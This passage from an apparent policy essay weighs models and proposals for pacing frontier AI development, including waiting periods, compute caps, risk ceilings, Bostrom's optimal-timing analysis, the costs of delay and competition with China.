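Researchers sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose a safe system would bring total benefits worth 100, and researchers have a 5% chance of wrongly condemning it. That adds 4.5 to the expected loss from waiting, so q must exceed 0.27 instead of 0.18.

A rival may also deploy a similar system in the meantime. If there is a 50% chance that the rival causes the same disaster anyway, waiting has half the benefit, and q has to exceed 0.36.

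Other omitted factors favour waiting. Researchers may find a way to remove the danger, so the developer could still deploy the system later. A delay mostly postpones benefits, although a patient who dies in the meantime loses them for good.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligent AI could protect people from other threats, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. Delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all other dangers combined, and to raise it if not.

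The rule also assumes that developers can't learn from a system's use. If a developer could deploy a system, notice the harm early and withdraw it, L would be much smaller and there would be less reason to wait. Finally, nobody knows p, L or q for a real frontier model. The rule is most useful for finding out what two people disagree about, since someone who expects a disaster and someone who thinks laboratory research is useless may be arguing about different variables.

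### Economists on slow adoption

Economists have built more detailed models of the same choice, and their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different ways of learning.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy in this model is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and add the others as confidence grows.

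Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors that adopt the technology could not switch back, and the damage in each sector is one to five times its output. Society's estimate of the chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

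Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. They assume that the damage a technology can do grows with its abilities, so faster growth means more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less by comparison.

They assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone adopts the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption may speed up learning or increase the risk, and that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse. The model is a good argument for keeping AI out of the most dangerous uses for longer than other uses. The 40-year figure is much less informative because it depends on guesses about the rate of learning and the size of the damage.

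Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. The model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts AI. That chance is 50% if half the economy adopts AI and zero if none of it does.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 2. Society values the second period at 90% of the first. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm, p, is below 50%. But full adoption in the first period reveals any harm, and people can then stop using AI. The expected value is 1.9 − 2.9p, which is positive as long as p is below about 66%. So it can be worth adopting something that will probably do harm, in order to find out. (The manuscript's general formula for this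 threshold has a sign error, so these figures come from working through the model directly.)

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting AI. The table shows how the possibility of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period.

| How people discover the harm | If they can undo adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
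| Through use | Adopt faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Optimists are people who expect the benefits to exceed the harm. Gans was thinking of harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, not human extinction. Gans's model probably overstates the case for adopting AI quickly, because finding a harm rarely requires near-full adoption. A gradual release can usually reveal a fairly common flaw while exposing only a small share of users to it. The case for quick adoption is stronger for harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses AI, which Gans notes that laboratory studies tend to miss.

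*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning in a model where nobody can reverse the spread of a technology. It recommends a cap on how far a company can expand the technology in each period, which the regulator raises as good news arrives. The regulator often doesn't know what the company has learned or how little it cares about harm to others. A cap still protects the public reasonably well, because the company is free to go slower if it privately learns something worrying. Among equally protective policies, it is also the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway. Deciding how high to set the cap still requires the same guesses as the simple rule.

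### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he examines how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, and compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

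Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

People can also wait for researchers to reduce the risk. These are some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when a year of life counts the same whenever it comes:

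| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year raises the chance of surviving the launch from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. But someone with 40 years to live has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. The two nearly cancel out, so the best delay is short. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year raises the chance of survival from 50% to 55%, a relative improvement of 10%, which far outweighs the chance of dying during the wait.

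Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, when the fast progress ends. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and pausing briefly before putting it to full use.

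These results depend heavily on counting only people alive now. Bostrom notes that when future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that the interests of existing people obviously shouldn't be the basis for society's decisions. Someone replied, correctly, that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived, but that doesn't show they should.

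The calculation is also about a system that could end ageing, so few of its conclusions apply to an ordinary new model. Delaying a slightly better chatbot for a month doesn't lead to 170,000 deaths a day, and deploying it doesn't risk killing everyone.

### Waiting periods and caps on computing

Current proposals mostly try to slow the use of AI to build more capable AI. In November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on this use. Companies have used AI for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model might design its own successor with no human involved, which Amodei considers dangerous. A waiting period would separate the two. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that period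 substantially.

As worded, the rule would let a company sell the model during the wait, so customers would lose nothing immediately, although later models would be delayed. Sixty days is about 43 working days, roughly twice the example period for outside testing in the EU's code of practice. That would leave time for a second round of tests if the first found a problem.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That gives ten working days, the same as METR had with Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also postponed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial".

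In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which suggests starting with a temporary pause and then choosing between two longer-lasting limits. The first would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. The second would let companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Eventually, outside assessors would enforce a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Over a year, a company that stayed just within that limit would have about an 11% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and three such companies together would have about a 30% chance.

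In November the group worked out a simpler version, a cap on the share of its computing that a company may use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15%. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its computing for this work and 19% to serve customers. Each company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them.

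Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that caps like this have become popular because computing is easy to measure, but that they also look easy to game. A company might, for example, describe an experiment as customer work and then train on the results. Larsen and Dean guard against this by counting customer work separately when it feeds back into training, but they admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. An auditor would have to judge many borderline projects that the company would usually understand better.

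### How much time would these measures gain?

The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects with its own model of AI progress. The first five estimates below are from Lifland, and the last is from Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
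| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself | About a year |

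These figures are rough. The estimates for the longer waiting period are the middle of a wide range, and they assume the rule covers every small improvement to a model from January 2027. Companies would surely argue that many improvements were too minor to count. Lifland also thinks the estimate for the late pretraining run is slightly too low.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the same model, in which a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. These results agree well with Lifland's, but they aren't independent support, because any error in the model would affect both.

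The time gained is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. It is still longer than the waiting period, presumably because each model arrives a little late, so researchers also start using it later to develop the next one. Delaying a pretraining run gains even less time, since the company's other research continues as before.

Gould and Bostock point out that the current proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. A 60-day wait gains about four months on their figures. But the agency could extend the wait, and the time gained would come late in development, when researchers have stronger models to study. If Bostrom is right about that stage, four months of work at that point could be more useful than a year of work earlier.

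### Why some researchers want years

Larsen and Dean think that even the extra year from their own cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more lasting. Lifland, who wants an immediate pause and an international deal, thinks the US should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

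They want to wait years because their initial estimate of the danger is very high and they expect research to reduce it slowly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much the length of the wait depends on those two judgements. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI develops at full speed for the 18 months after it fully automates software engineering. To keep the monthly risk under a ceiling of roughly 1%, researchers would have to halve the danger from the final model almost six times. That would take about 17 months if a company devoted all its computing to safety.

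Gan also assumes that development can run at most 12 months late before a rival catches up, which allows 30 months in all. The 17 months of safety research fit within that limit, though the company also needs time to build the models. If safety research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and no policy could both keep the risk under the ceiling and meet the deadline. A regulator would have to promise to meet both limits without knowing how productive the research will be.

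One of Gan's solutions is to do the safety research first, then follow the original AI development schedule after a delay. Growth in computing power makes the delay less wasteful. If computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can spend much of the rest on safety. In one version, designed for the case where safety research turns out fairly unproductive, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

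An 8% chance of permanently losing control of AI is still high, so someone who accepts these numbers would understandably want much more time. Someone who estimates the risk at full speed to be 5% would need to halve it far fewer times to get below the same ceiling, and might accept Amodei's waiting period. To enforce a ceiling, the regulator would also have to measure the monthly risk, which nobody can do reliably yet.

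### Lost medicines and lost growth

If AI would otherwise have saved lives, delaying it means that some people die who could have lived. About 170,000 people die each day, so about 21 million would die during a delay of 126 days. Superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths only if it ended death on the day it arrived. New treatments would still need trials, factories and doctors, so many of these people would die anyway. But even 2% of 21 million is more than 400,000 people, and supporters of a delay should be willing to say that they accept a loss of life of that kind.

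These proposals all have the advantage of leaving current models available to hospitals and laboratories. A cap on capabilities research might even improve services in the short run, because companies would need another use for the computing. A company that raised the share of its computing used to serve customers from 19% to 70% could serve far more people, though perhaps with a slightly older model.

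A stricter limit on risk would cost customers more. In Gan's version with an 8% chance of catastrophe, they lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They get no AI services at all for the first two years, because every chip is used for safety research or development. No government is likely to switch off a service used by hundreds of millions of people for that long. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate, the cheapest policy of this type needs only 7.5 months of research at the start and costs 4.1% of the five-year value.

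Axios reports that expectations about AI support roughly 40% of the American stock market, and that a third of the country's wealth depends on the same shares. A sudden halt could therefore hurt people who have never used a chatbot. This is a good reason to announce limits early and tighten them gradually rather than forgo them, since a serious AI disaster would presumably hurt the same shares.

### China and other rivals

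Opponents of a slowdown fear that the US would lose its lead to China. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped advancing altogether. On those estimates, the US could keep its lead through a 60- to 90-day waiting period, but a 15% computing cap might let China catch up. A slowdown of several years would need China's agreement, or some way of slowing China as well.

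China's pace depends partly on American companies, according to Lifland and colleagues. Chinese developers train models on the answers of American ones, and might also steal American methods and weights, so slower progress in the US would give them less to copy. This seems right while China is behind, but the effect would shrink as China caught up. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would also restrain China in other ways and supports three bills for that purpose. Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. That is a sensible defence of a delay of months, and Amodei does not use it to defend a longer one.

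Fear of China may be losing its influence in Washington. Leicht thinks Congress and the administration could soon be willing to restrain American companies with or without a deal, and that they will choose a crude measure, such as banning new models, if nobody has prepared a better one.

### Acting alone

A company that waits while others don't may lose customers and staff and leave less careful developers in the lead. Amodei replies that good practices spread, a process Anthropic calls a "race to the top". It asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies often become more interested in the practices soon afterwards.

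Rivals may well copy a company that waits 14 days, since doing so takes little sacrifice. It is harder to believe that they would copy a nine-month lag to attract recruits. Amodei thinks the effect is greatest when the company setting the example is also in the lead, but Mowshowitz objects that staying in the lead encourages everyone else to race towards superintelligence too. Published and audited figures for computing would help, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can see that its rivals have done so, though a law that bound all of them would help more.

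### A temporary delay that becomes permanent

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. A short moratorium could harden into a permanent ban. A pause that came too early might seem pointless afterwards, making people less willing to pause when it mattered. Research could move to secret military projects or less careful countries. Chips could keep improving during the pause, creating the kind of overhang that worries Carlsmith.

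A waiting period avoids some of this because it ends by default, without the company having to persuade anyone. With a safety case, the company must wait until reviewers accept its argument, so timid reviewers or an impossible standard could block deployment indefinitely. But the agency in Amodei's plan could extend the waiting period substantially, so a law would need to set what evidence justifies an extension, how long it can last and who can appeal. Otherwise, repeated extensions could amount to a ban that nobody voted for.

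Growing computing power is a more awkward problem. Gan's company starts late, then uses the added power to keep to the original pace while continuing its safety research. A company whose limits expired could use the same chips to develop AI faster. So a long delay needs a plan for lifting the limits slowly, but a 60-day wait for one model probably doesn't.

### An advantage for the companies already ahead

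Rules often favor the leading companies that help write them. Small companies struggle to pay for audits that a large one can easily afford, and Bostrom warns that badly designed rules could add paperwork without reducing the real risks. A percentage cap also preserves existing differences. If one company has ten times as much computing as another, 15% of its computing is still ten times as much as 15% of the other's.

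A waiting period is less open to this criticism. It applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it mostly binds the leading company and gives the others time to catch up. If the law compares a new model with the best in the world, rather than with the company's own last model, followers might escape the wait altogether. That would be better for competition, but it would also let several companies reach a dangerous level together without any of them having to wait.

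Amodei also says that people should still be able to sue companies that comply with the new law for harm they cause carelessly, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. Congress could test how sincere the leading companies are by exempting small developers and making the largest pay for the audits.
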